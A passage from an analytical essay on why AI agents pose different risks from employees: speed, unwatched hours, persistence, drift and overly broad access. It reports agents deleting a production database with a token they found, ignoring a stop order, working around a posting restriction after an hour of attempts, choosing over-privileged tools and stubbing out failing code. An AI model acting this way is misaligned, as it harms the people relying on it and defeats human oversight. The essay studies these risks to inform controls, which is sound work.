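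The 48,000-file deletion also supports the objection. At 3.75 seconds a step, an agent would need about 50 hours to delete 48,218 files one at a time. The script deleted them in 103 seconds and would have run just as fast if the developer had written it.

An engineer usually makes one decision and then looks at what happened. GitLab's engineer saw his mistake within seconds and made no further changes that relied on it. An agent can make hundreds of decisions in a row before anyone looks, and later decisions may build on an early mistake. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) calls this a cascade, in which one error influences several later events. Cursor found that its swarms needed ways to correct errors "before small mistakes become foundational". *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) distinguishes agents from ordinary AI tools by their ability to plan and adapt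 over long sequences of actions with little human oversight.

*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes five trials in which an agent chose a research question and wrote a paper on it. The agents worked for 6.5 to 11.7 hours before producing a draft, and humans only set up access to the model and opened the terminal. In three of the trials, the agent mistook an old message for a new one and extended its deadline by up to 260 seconds. One agent noticed the mistake and withdrew the extension. The error was trivial, but a few extra minutes are easy to miss in a log that covers many hours.

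Checking the finished work may not reveal errors like these. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewers who see only an agent's outputs cannot reliably catch its mistakes, so someone has to judge its actions while it is running. This is demanding when the agent takes a step every few seconds.

The reply has weaknesses too, since agents also see the effects of what they do. Claude Code, for example, reported its own mistake to the developer. Long unsupervised runs are not yet typical either. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 86 deployed systems in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. A GPT-5.5 agent could take ten steps in under 40 seconds, so this limit does more to restrict how many decisions build on one another than what a single script can do.

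The objection is therefore right about the best-known deletions, in which a single command that a person could have typed did the damage. It is weaker for long series of small decisions, such as the agent's overpayments in the accounts office. The speed there comes from the agent, because each payment requires a separate judgement that no ordinary tool could make for the clerk.

### Harm that accumulates and harm done in a single act

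Knight's losses grew with every trade. If its staff had disconnected the router after five minutes rather than 45, Knight would have made about 440,000 trades at the average rate, instead of 4 million. When harm accumulates like this, the loss formula introduced earlier applies, and faster detection and faster containment both reduce the harm. Detection alone is not enough. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, watched an agent bulk-delete and archive hundreds of her emails, and TechRadar reports that it continued after she told it to stop.

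Other harm is complete after one act, so faster alerts would not prevent it. In December 2025 a Claude Code agent deleted most of a user's Mac with one command. Willison (2025) reproduced Claude's explanation that the command listed three folders for deletion and then, by accident, the symbol for the user's entire home directory. Tom's Guide's *'I guessed instead of verifying'* reports that another agent erased the production database of the software company PocketOS and its backups in 9 seconds.

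People can limit gradual harm only if they respond before it is complete. The script deleted the 48,218 files one after another, and a person who stopped it after a minute would have saved about 20,000 of them if it ran at a steady pace. A team that needs 13 minutes to log in would have been too late to save any.

Speed still matters for harm done in a single act, because a faster agent reaches a destructive command sooner. Suppose one command in 100,000 does irreversible damage. An engineer who runs 100 commands a day would take about 1,000 working days, or four years, to reach one on average. An agent that runs 960 an hour would take 104 hours. If a firm needed all 100,000 commands run, using engineers instead would delay the expected damage but not reduce it, because the risk per command is the same.

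Preventing this kind of harm means checking the command before it runs, or making sure in advance that somebody can undo it. The automatic checker in *SAFETY SENTRY* added 1.57 seconds to each 3.75-second step, which would slow the agent from 960 steps an hour to about 680. GitLab recovered from the deletion of its database because an engineer had happened to copy it about six hours earlier. Its regular backups had been failing unnoticed, and copying the data back took around 18 hours.

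After its S3 outage, Amazon changed the tool so that it removes servers more slowly and cannot take any part of the system below the minimum capacity it needs. The slower pace gives people time to notice a mistake that would previously have taken effect at once, and the minimum applies even if nobody notices.

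## Working without sleep or absence

Slowing a tool down, as Amazon did, helps only if somebody is at work to notice its mistakes. Because an AI agent doesn't need sleep or time off, it can work more hours in a week than an employee, including hours when no supervisor is present, and it can keep trying at a task after a person would have given up or asked for help. These effects do different amounts of damage, though they are easy to confuse.

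### Longer hours and unwatched hours

A full-time employee works about 40 of the 168 hours in a week. At the clerk's pace of 10 payments an hour, an agent that never stopped would make 1,680 payments a week instead of 400, and about 17 overpayments instead of 4. Four or five clerks working in shifts would do the same, and a firm that runs a night shift normally puts a supervisor on it.

It may not do so for software. If the supervisor in the accounts office leaves at 18:00 on Friday and returns at 09:00 on Monday, an agent can work for 63 hours in between. The table shows the average result if 1% of payments are €50 overpayments and the finance director can accept a loss of €2,500.

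| Agent's pace | Payments over the weekend | Loss by Monday | When the loss reaches €2,500 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 an hour, like the clerk | 630 | €315 | Not that weekend |
| 100 an hour | 6,300 | €3,150 | Sunday, 20:00 |
| 1,000 an hour | 63,000 | €31,500 | Friday, 23:00 |

For small errors like these, an unwatched weekend is dangerous mainly if the agent is also fast. By the time the supervisor returns on Monday, an agent working at the clerk's pace has done little harm, but the fastest agent has lost more than twelve times the acceptable amount.

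An automatic alert doesn't solve this if nobody reads it. If a monitoring program flags the overpayments at 19:00 on Friday and emails the supervisor, who opens the message on Monday morning, the detection lag is an hour at most but the containment lag is 62 hours. Software companies keep engineers on call for this reason. GitLab's engineers ended an outage on Saturday, 24 October 2020, after 69 minutes. Keeping one person at a desk around the clock takes at least 4.2 full-time supervisors, before allowing for holidays and illness, which would offset part of the firm's savings from using an agent.

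A cheaper option is to give agents only low-risk work overnight. The computer scientist Yoav Shoham told Fortune (2026) that today's agents suit simple, low-stakes tasks with a high tolerance for error, such as reading 10,000 websites overnight and picking out interesting items. A mistake in that job wastes some computing time, which is less serious than losing money in the payment run before anyone arrives.

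### How long agents run

Agents now work through nights and weekends on some large software projects. In May 2026, Jarred Sumner used Anthropic's Claude to translate Bun, his program for running JavaScript outside a web browser, from the programming language Zig into Rust. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) reports that translating 535,496 lines took 11 days and used about 50 automated workflows, with up to 64 copies of Claude running at once. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. Sumner has an interest in the result because he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, but he published an hourly record of the work.

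The work took 11 days, but no single agent ran for all of it. Each workflow was a loop in which one agent wrote or repaired a piece of code and at least two others looked for faults in it before moving on to the next piece. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that the bulk translation took about two days, and most of the remaining time went on making the translated code work.

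The workflows needed supervision, and Sumner monitored them for most of the 11 days. About two minutes into the first full run, the agents began using commands that interfered with one another's changes. Later, when he asked them to get the code to compile, they replaced functions that caused errors with placeholders. He changed the instructions, and the problem stopped a few hours later. The finished translation still broke 19 things that had worked before, and his team has since fixed them all.

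In the hourly record, time of day made little difference to the agents' output. Between midnight and 6 a.m. Pacific time, a quarter of the day, they made 1,577 of their 6,502 commits, or 24%. More than half of the commits fell on one day, 6 May, but without that day the share is still 23%. If the clerk's login released payments at 3 a.m. on a Sunday, someone would probably ask him why. The same activity is normal for an agent, so the firm loses that warning sign, and a thief who stole the agent's login could use it at night without attracting attention.

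Other accounts describe even longer projects. Cursor reports that hundreds of its agents worked together on a single codebase for weeks. *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that a swarm of agents built Cursor's experimental browser in a week with no human help, although Cursor's chief executive claimed only that the browser "kind of works". The Pragmatic Engineer quotes OpenAI as saying that the most valuable work of its coding agent, Codex, takes hours or days rather than minutes. All of these claims come from companies that sell agents and concern their most ambitious projects.

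In ordinary use, agents work for much shorter periods. Anthropic measured how long Claude Code works before handing back to the user, and the median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes in January 2026, up from less than 25 minutes in October 2025. These figures are several months old and cover people at a keyboard giving an agent one request after another, so they probably understate how long newer agents run when nobody is waiting for the result.

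However, an agent doesn't need to run for long on any one task to operate continuously. The agent in the accounts office could start afresh with each invoice, finish in a few seconds and still work all weekend, because another invoice is always waiting. A firm that considers only how long its agent can run on one task may overlook the 63 hours it could spend on very short tasks over a weekend.

### METR's time horizon

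METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, publishes a widely quoted measure of AI progress called the "time horizon". A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in the time a human expert needs, at which METR predicts that the model will succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the figure measures a task's difficulty, not how long an agent works or can work alone. Reading it as running time can make agents appear to run for longer than they do.

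METR calculates a model's time horizon using tasks mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and times those who succeed. It then has the model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve to its success rate as the tasks get longer. When agents succeed, they are typically several times as fast as people, so a model with a two-hour horizon might finish a two-hour task in half an hour, or fail at it.

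METR also does not count a series of separate jobs as one long task. It treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. By the same reasoning, a weekend of invoices is a very short task done 63,000 times, so the accounts agent needs only a short time horizon to work through the weekend.

Anthropic warned against comparing its measurements with METR's, in a passage that Ftrain reposted. METR had estimated that a model could do tasks that take a person nearly five hours, but tested it in an idealised setting with no human interaction. In practice, Claude stops to ask questions and users interrupt it. METR (2026) adds that all of its tasks with measured human times are self-contained, whereas most months-long human projects require collaboration. Even a very long time horizon would not show that an agent could replace an employee for that length of time.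 METR also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

### Persistence

A person who cannot finish a task usually stops eventually and asks for help, which also tells a colleague what they are trying to do. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), earlier AI models often stopped too, returning to the user when they met a technical restriction. A newer model, which OpenAI designed to work alone for very long periods, often kept trying and sometimes looked for ways around the restriction.

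In one test, OpenAI told a model to post its results only to an internal Slack channel. The task's own instructions asked for the results to be posted on GitHub, a public website, and the model followed those instead. A restriction should have prevented it from posting there, but the model got past it after an hour of trying. Less persistent models had given up on that part of the task.

OpenAI quickly closed the public post, but other people had already seen it and used the method in their own entries to the same competition. Six successive record entries cited it. Nobody could have reversed the leak, but it did little harm because it concerned a faster way to train a small language model. If the same hour of persistence had exposed a customer list, the harm could have been serious.

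Repeated attempts can turn a small chance of success into a large one. Suppose each attempt to get past a restriction has a 1% chance of success. A person who gives up after three attempts succeeds about 3% of the time, while an agent that makes 200 attempts succeeds about 87% of the time. At one step every 3.75 seconds, 200 attempts take 12.5 minutes. These figures assume that attempts are independent, which real attempts are not. All 200 will fail if the restriction has no weakness, but an agent that learns from its failures may need far fewer attempts to find a weakness that exists.

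An agent that keeps trying is more likely to get past a restriction, but its repeated failures can also warn a supervisor, provided that someone is there to respond. If an alert had gone out at the first failure in OpenAI's test, someone would have had up to an hour to stop the model before it posted anything.

People can also be persistent, and the median fraud in ACFE's study lasted a year. But those employees were stealing for themselves. An employee who is blocked by a restriction while doing the firm's work has little reason to spend the night trying to get around it. In OpenAI's examples, the model was trying to complete its assigned task, so a firm cannot rely on the lack of a selfish motive to prevent such persistence.

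OpenAI's account describes a few incidents but does not say how often they occurred. The company paused the model's internal use, trained it further and added a monitor that can halt a session, then restored limited access. OpenAI had seen no serious evasion of its safeguards in the several weeks before it published the account. The model's persistence was also valuable, since the same model had earlier disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry.

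### How an employee's absence exposes fraud

Banks have long used employees' absences to detect fraud. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Required Absences from Sensitive Positions* (1996) tells American banks to keep employees in sensitive jobs, such as trading and wire transfers, away from their duties for at least two consecutive weeks. The covering letter explains that most frauds "require the continual presence of the wrongdoer". The Federal Reserve issued the guidance after illegal activities had caused large trading losses, and kept the requirement when it revised the guidance in October 2025.

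The Federal Reserve wants a bank employee's holiday to last long enough for all pending transactions to clear. During that time, the bank must cut off the employee's remote access and stop colleagues from carrying out instructions the employee sends. Most importantly, someone else must do the employee's daily work, because that brings unusual activity to light.

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, also recommends two uninterrupted weeks away from work. Its manual, as quoted in BankersOnline's *What Is Required for Vacations by the FDIC?*, explains that an embezzler usually has to be present to manipulate records and answer questions from customers and colleagues. If a bank's policy falls short of two weeks, examiners should encourage its board to review the policy and its exceptions every year, according to BankersOnline's *Bankers' Time Off*.

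The rule can also expose honest mistakes that went unnoticed because nobody else had done the job. If the overpaying clerk goes away for two weeks, his replacement may withhold payment on an invoice that exceeds its purchase order, and the supplier may then ask why the firm always paid such invoices before.

Employers with compulsory leave or job rotation had smaller and shorter frauds in ACFE's 2026 data. The median loss was $65,000, compared with $128,000 at employers without either, and the median duration was 8 months instead of 12. Only 8% of defrauded employers with fewer than 100 employees had such a policy.

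As with ACFE's other controls, this is only an association. ACFE counts leave and rotation as one control, so nobody can tell from its data which of them helps. Employers with the policy also lost less per month, about $8,100 compared with $10,700 at those without it. Exposing fraud sooner should shorten it, but would not obviously reduce the amount stolen each month unless the policy also made thieves more afraid of being caught. Other controls at the same employers may explain part of the difference.

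Refusing to take holidays is a warning sign of fraud. According to ACFE, cases in which the perpetrator had refused holidays had a median loss of $250,000, more than twice the median for all cases. The figure covers only people who committed fraud, so it doesn't show how many honest employees also refuse holidays. The sign is useless for an agent, because the firm bought the agent to work without breaks.

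### What could replace leave for an agent

The Federal Reserve's guidance concerns employees, but each of its conditions suggests a question about an agent. The table gives one possible translation.

| Condition for employees | Possible equivalent for an agent |
| --- | --- |
| Two weeks away, or longer if transactions are still pending | Suspend the agent until its payments have cleared and suppliers have had time to query them |
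| No remote access | Suspend all its credentials, including those that its scripts and scheduled jobs use |
| Nobody carries out the absent employee's instructions | Stop its sub-agents and keep its saved notes from the replacement |
| Another employee does the daily work | Give the invoices to a person or to an agent built on a different model |

The choice of replacement matters most, because a second copy of the same model would probably repeat the first one's mistakes. Cursor gives its agents "periodic fresh starts" to keep them focused, but these do not provide an independent check because the same kind of agent continues the work.

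A two-week suspension would be expensive for a firm whose agent does the work of a hundred clerks. Continuous rotation, which the Federal Reserve allows as an alternative for smaller banks, is more practical. Each week the firm could send invoices from a different tenth of its suppliers to a second model or to a person, without stopping the agent. It could also have a second model process last month's invoices again and compare the decisions, which would be too tedious for a clerk. These checks can make an agent easier to supervise than an employee on this point, but the firm has to decide to set them up, whereas employees need holidays anyway and a bank only has to organise the time they take off.

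### Fatigue and drift

An AI agent doesn't get tired. A clerk is more likely to miss a wrong price near the end of a long day, but an agent that starts afresh with each invoice handles the last one of the week in the same condition as the first.

In the loss model, the clerk's fatigue matters less than his reviewer's. If tiredness doubles the clerk's error rate, the expected loss before the firm stops him rises only from €540 to €580, though the firm loses the money in about half the time. If tiredness instead halves the reviewer's chance of recognising an error, the loss rises to €1,040. Agents don't tire, but they may make the reviewer's fatigue worse, since a supervisor who returns on Monday to a weekend's worth of payments will be tired long before he has checked them.

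Agents also tend to drift on long tasks, which means their work gradually moves away from the instructions. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs. Training its new model specifically to remember them helped it follow them for longer, though OpenAI published no figures for the improvement. Cursor still needed fresh starts to combat "drift and tunnel vision", and some of its agents ran for far too long.

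Drift can be hard for a user to notice. In *Share your experience with Long-running Agents*, a thread on Cursor's forum, one user describes an agent that departed from the agreed plan and began to reorganise existing code. The agent mentioned the change only deep inside a very long record of its work. The user noticed it in a commit but mistakenly let the agent continue, thinking the change might be an improvement. A smaller overnight task with a three-hour limit went well. This is one person's experience, but it fits what the two companies report.

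An agent that starts afresh with each invoice avoids drift because it has no long history in which to lose its instructions, but it also has no memory of the previous invoice. After four or five queries from the same supplier, a clerk might realise that he has been misreading its prices. The agent can notice such a mistake only if the firm gives it a record of its earlier payments.

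## Breadth of delegated authority

The firm has to let the accounts agent read the payment history to give it a record of its earlier payments, and each new task tends to add another permission. An agent with wide access can cause a large loss even if it works slowly and only during office hours.

### How an agent acquires access

An agent usually runs under its user's login. If a clerk installs an agent on his office computer to help with invoices, the computer treats it like any other program he opens, so it can read every file he can. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) describes the same pattern in coding agents, which gain access to the operator's files, credentials and network as soon as they are installed. According to *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026), most agents are also allowed to do everything a tool can do, such as changing any file on the disk, even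 when the job concerns only one project folder.

The firm then issues *access tokens*, strings of characters that a program sends instead of a password. A token generally works for any program that has a copy, whatever task the firm created the token for. Several tokens and tools may also give access to the same data. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) gives the example of ChatGPT, which can reach a user's Google Drive through a tool made for Drive, through a browser with the user's Google login, or by running code with a token. Removing the Drive tool may leave the other two routes open.

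Agents also find credentials that nobody meant to give them. People leave passwords and tokens in spreadsheets, scripts and configuration files, and an agent that reads files to do its work may come across them. A clerk might never open those files, but an agent can search thousands of them in seconds.

An agent can pass its access on to other agents. If the accounts agent starts ten sub-agents and gives each a copy of its tokens, a sub-agent that only needs to read one invoice can also release payments. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that a sub-agent should never receive broader authority than its part of the task requires.

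Access acquired in these ways tends to last. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes a gap between a coding agent's mandate and its real authority that can persist after a session ends and look different in the next task. In *Signals in the Noise*, a study based partly on 14 expert interviews, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) concluded that operators review an agent's work less critically as it proves useful, and gradually give up decisions they never meant to delegate.

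### Instructions, intentions and permissions

A principal's instructions to an agent, the authority the principal intends it to have, and the actions its credentials permit can all differ. The table shows these differences for the accounts agent and for three examples from the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance that six cybersecurity agencies from five countries wrote together. The guidance mentions only the access that the calendar bot and the email assistant have, so their tasks in the table are invented.

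| Agent | What someone told it to do | What the principal meant it to be able to do | What its credentials permit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accounts agent | Pay this invoice | Pay invoices that match their orders | Pay any account and change suppliers' bank details |
| Calendar bot | Find a free hour | See the meetings of the person asking | See everyone's meetings |
| Email assistant | Draft a reply | Write in its user's inbox | Write in any inbox |
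| Update agent | Install a security patch | Install software on company devices | Change files across the system, including the firewall logs |

*Least privilege* is the principle that every program and user should have only the access that the job requires. The computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder stated it in 1975. They also held that access should rest on "permission rather than exclusion", so a program starts with no access and receives each permission for a reason. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* points out that coding agents usually reverse this, because they start with all their user's access and somebody has to take it away.

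Firms have never fully applied least privilege to employees either. According to *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026), they settled for granting permissions by role because nobody could give a person a new set of permissions for every task. For example, a clerk whose job is to pay suppliers has a login that can pay any supplier on any day. Firms tolerate these excess permissions because the people who hold them never use most of them, according to *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026).

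An agent is more likely than an employee to use permissions that its task doesn't require. A clerk who can change suppliers' bank details may not know it, and if he does, he has no reason to change them while paying an invoice. An agent that meets an obstacle may try any permission that looks as if it could help, including one that no employee has ever used.

### Powers that a firm would normally divide

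In one scenario in the guidance, an agent approves purchases and writes to suppliers. To reduce friction, the organisation gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and checks these permissions only once, when it deploys the agent. An attacker who takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow can then alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out each step, so the organisation takes longer to notice the attack.

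A firm with separation of duties would divide these powers among several employees. Combining them in one agent is dangerous even without an attacker. An agent that misread a supplier's price could change the contract to the wrong price, approve an invoice at that price and confirm it by email. The records would all match, so a reviewer who compared the invoice with the contract would find nothing wrong. In the loss model, this lowers *p0*, the reviewer's chance of recognising a divergent act.

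The update agent in the table can both make changes and erase the record of them. In the guidance, a malicious insider asks it to install a patch and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, although the insider is not in the IT group authorized to give such orders.

Combinations of permissions are also harder to review than single permissions. Five permissions form 10 pairs, and ten form 45. A manager who approves a tenth permission on its own merits also creates nine new pairs, and may not notice that one of them lets the agent both add a supplier and pay it.

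Giving each agent fewer powers doesn't fully remove the risk of broad authority if the agents work together. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) examines how the permissions of agents in different departments of a company may combine. If one agent can change bank details and another pays whatever account is on file, together they can send money to the wrong account, although neither could alone. Two employees with the same powers could make the same mistake, but the one making the payment might ask why the details had changed.

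### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, a Cursor coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the company's production database, the live database that its customers rely on. The company's founder, Jer Crane, published a long account on X the next day, titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

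The agent was doing a routine task in the *staging environment*, where the company tests changes before customers see them. It ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a *volume*, a virtual disk at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. It needed a token to do this, so it searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and did not know that it could also delete data. The agent used the token to send Railway a single command, which deleted the volume in nine seconds, along with its backups, which Railway stored on the same volume.

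When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. It also listed the safety rules it had broken, including one against running destructive commands the user had not requested. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* advises caution about details from the chatbot itself. A model's later explanation may sound convincing without identifying the real cause, but Railway has confirmed the command, the token and the deletion.

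If the guess about staging was the cause, it was a fairly ordinary mistake. Had the agent's credentials worked only in staging, the same guess could have lost, at worst, some test data. But its token let it do anything in the company's Railway account.

Crane alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, within ten minutes. The newest backup that Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from rental companies that no longer had their bookings. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild the bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

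Railway recovered the data, and Crane announced this on Sunday, according to Leib (2026) in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* for ABC News. Cooper said his team restored the data within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane. Crane's account of the delay is not quite consistent, since he quotes a reply from Cooper soon after the deletion but also complains that Cooper had not responded in public. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the recovery as "apparently in full". Some reports published before the recovery, including one from Techzine, still describe months of data as impossible to recover completely.

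Railway had kept separate "disaster backups" at another site. According to its own account, Mahmoud Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the deletion made the backups look unavailable in Railway's interface. Crane did not know that the token could delete the database or that a copy would survive. Not knowing about the copy did no harm, but it meant he could not have relied on it.

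Crane and Railway disagree about whether the token's access could have been restricted. Crane wrote that Railway gave every token complete power and offered no way to limit it. Abdelwahab replied that customers could limit a token to one workspace or project, and that this one covered the whole account, the widest scope available. He conceded that Railway had not made the choice clear and that "the path of least resistance" gave more access than the work required.

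Both could be partly right. Abdelwahab describes tokens that differ in where they work, and he mentions no limits on what they can do there. Apps that act for a user can have finer permissions, but through a separate login system. A token limited to PocketOS's production project would have protected its other projects, but it could presumably still have deleted the production volume, even though Crane only wanted to manage domains.

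Railway's website already gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, so a person who made the same mistake there could have reversed it. The older command that the agent used took effect at once, so a script or an agent could not undo it. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to commands from programs.

A customer with the username sungkhum asked on Railway's forum, in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, what the company would do to prevent a repeat. Not everyone blamed Railway, and one reply said customers should be fine as long as they did not leave a production key in a random file. That advice is sensible, but it depends on people knowing which of their keys are production keys, and Crane thought the key in this incident was for domains.

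### The Amazon Web Services outage

At PocketOS, the agent found a credential that nobody had given it. In the December 2025 AWS outage, Amazon's agent Kiro apparently worked with the permissions of the engineer using it. The Financial Times based its report on four people familiar with the outage and on other Amazon employees. Amazon published a rebuttal and answered reporters' questions.

| Point | Press reports | Amazon's explanation |
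| --- | --- | --- |
| What happened | Engineers let Kiro make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment" | A user had configured access controls wrongly, and the use of an AI tool was a coincidence |
| Permissions | AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator, with the same permissions | The engineer had "broader permissions than expected" |
| Approval | The engineers did not need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require | Kiro asks for authorisation by default, and users choose which actions it may take |
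| Effect | A 13-hour interruption to one system | One cost-tracking service in one of 39 regions, with no enquiries from customers |
| Second outage | Another Amazon AI tool, Q Developer, caused an earlier one | No second event affected AWS |

A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second outage had happened elsewhere in Amazon. This fits Amazon's statement that AWS was unaffected, but it also means that something did happen. Outsiders cannot tell how much an AI tool contributed to it.

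The two accounts are largely consistent on permissions. The engineer could do more than AWS expected, and so could Kiro, if employees described the arrangement correctly. When Amazon insists that the cause was access control and not AI, it is saying that excessive authority turned a bad decision into an outage. Neither account shows whether an engineer with the same permissions would have chosen to delete the environment.

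After the outage, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to production systems. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* comments that adding this safeguard only afterwards doesn't fit well with the claim that the outage was simply user error. But peer review also catches engineers' careless mistakes, so requiring it doesn't show who was at fault.

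### Why principals grant wide access

Narrow permissions interrupt an agent's work. A *SAFETY SENTRY* agent takes about 960 steps an hour. If one step in twenty needs a permission that the agent lacks, and a person takes a minute to grant each one, that person spends 48 minutes granting permissions for every hour the agent works. A token that grants every permission removes all 48 interruptions and has no drawback until something goes wrong. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* describes common ways of deploying agents as a trade-off between excess permissions and friction while the agent runs.

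Firms also have trouble predicting which permissions an agent will need. An ordinary payment program does the same things every time, so a firm can list the permissions it needs. An agent is valuable because it can work out its own steps, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* argues that this tempts developers to give it many tools and broad credentials from the start. If the firm withholds a permission the agent turns out to need, the agent fails at the kind of unusual task that justified buying it.

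Pressure to use agents can also lead developers to grant them broader permissions. Engadget and the Financial Times reported that Amazon's leadership set a goal for 80% of its developers to use AI for coding every week and closely tracked their progress. The goal did not require developers to grant wide permissions, but a developer who has to use an agent will probably prefer one that doesn't keep stopping for approval.

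Good performance may also lead to wider access. A user study in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) found that people grant agents more permissions than the agents need, and become less willing to do so after an agent makes a mistake. If people also become more willing when an agent seldom fails, that agent will accumulate permissions and have the most access when it makes its first serious error.

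The six agencies advise firms never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, and to use agents only for low-risk tasks that are not sensitive. CISA (2026), the American partner, announced the guidance on 1 May, a week after the PocketOS deletion. Under this advice, the accounts office could not use the agent for the payment run and would lose most of the savings. A firm that has already bought the agent for that job is unlikely to follow the advice in full.

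### Evidence on the permissions that agents hold

The best public data concern the tools that people connect to agents. Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute, classified 177,436 tools that developers had published for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software. He sorted them into tools that read data, tools that analyse it, and "action" tools that change something, for example by editing a file or sending an email. Between November 2024 and February 2026, action tools' share of use rose from 27% to 65%.

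General-purpose tools that let an agent control a browser or a whole computer drove most of this growth. They give an agent broader authority than a single-purpose tool, such as one that only sends cryptocurrency, because an agent in control of a logged-in browser can do nearly everything its user can do online.

Stein measured use by counting downloads, so he could not see whether anyone ran the tools or which credentials they gave them. Software development accounted for 90% of the downloads. Most action tools supported medium-stakes work, though tools for financial transactions were a fast-growing exception. The figures show that agents increasingly have the means to change things, but they do not measure how far agents' permissions exceed what they need.

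Evidence on excess permissions comes mostly from older technology. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites an analysis which found that 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows (automated scripts that test and publish code) had more privileges than they needed. It also cites a vendor's finding that accounts in cloud systems used only 1% of their permissions. Neither figure is specific to AI agents, and the vendor benefits if the problem looks large. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by another vendor, the security company Cyera, counts 188 cases in which agents caused harm without an attacker. The rate of harm can't be calculated from this count because nobody knows how many agents with similar access caused no harm.

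### Whether breadth is the principal's choice

These older figures support an objection to the whole argument. If almost every automated script already had too many permissions, the problem comes from how organisations manage access and has little to do with AI. The principal decides how broad an agent's authority is, unlike its speed, which comes with the software. A firm could give a clerk a login that opens everything, or give an agent one that opens almost nothing.

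Narrow access may be easier to arrange for an agent than for an employee. An agent's tasks arrive as machine-readable text, so software can work out the necessary permissions each time someone assigns one, as *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* argues. Nobody could do this for a clerk, so on this view a firm has less excuse for giving too much access to an agent than to an employee.

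The objection is right that no agent has to have wide access, but it depends on principals knowing how much access they are granting. The two incidents suggest that they often don't. Crane did not know what his token could do, and the AWS engineer had more permissions than Amazon expected. Before a firm can compare the risk of a broad token with the time it saves, it has to find out what the token gives access to, which in PocketOS's case was not obvious even to someone who used Railway every day. Competition makes firms less likely to check, because they see the time saved immediately and the harm may never happen.

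An agent's choices also affect how much of its authority it uses. In simulated tests, *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) found that agents chose powerful tools for tasks that a weaker one could complete, or switched to them after the weaker tool failed temporarily. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites results from 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents picked a tool with too much privilege more than 30% of the time. PocketOS's agent similarly looked for a stronger token after it hit a credential problem, although one incident cannot show how common this is outside simulations.

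*FORTIS* (2026), another test, calls over-privilege "a structural tendency in current frontier models". When a request covers several items, a model tends to choose a tool that works across all resources instead of using a narrower tool several times. If someone asked the accounts agent to correct three suppliers' addresses, it might use the tool that can rewrite the whole supplier list. A model may also choose a more powerful tool because an optional feature is missing.

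*When Lower Privileges Suffice* reduced this tendency significantly with further training, so it is not a fixed property of AI. While it lasts, giving excess permissions to an agent is riskier than giving them to an employee who ignores most of them. The principal chooses how much access to grant, and the model's habits help determine how much of the excess leads to divergent acts.

Some employees also have very wide authority. A finance director may be able to move more money than any agent in the accounts office. But the board can dismiss her, auditors examine her accounts, and she can be sued or prosecuted for what she does. These checks are far from perfect, since frauds by executives in ACFE's data typically lasted longest and cost most. Still, the checks give her personal reasons to be careful with powers she seldom uses.

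An agent has no job, savings or liberty to lose, so any pressure from the threat of losing them falls on the person who gave it access. At PocketOS, that person did not know he had given the agent access. His token gave it the same full control of the company's Railway account that he had, but the agent lacked his knowledge of which data was essential to the company.

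## How much human supervisors can check

Close supervision could make up for access that is too wide, but a supervisor can check only a limited amount of work. In the loss model, the accounts office can properly check only 100 of the agent's 1,000 payments an hour, so most overpayments go unseen. Its supervisor could glance at all 1,000 instead, but she would have 3.6 seconds for each rather than 36 and would probably miss many errors. Experiments on attention suggest that how well she judges each payment also depends on how many she checks, which the model doesn't take into account.

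### How many machines one person can supervise

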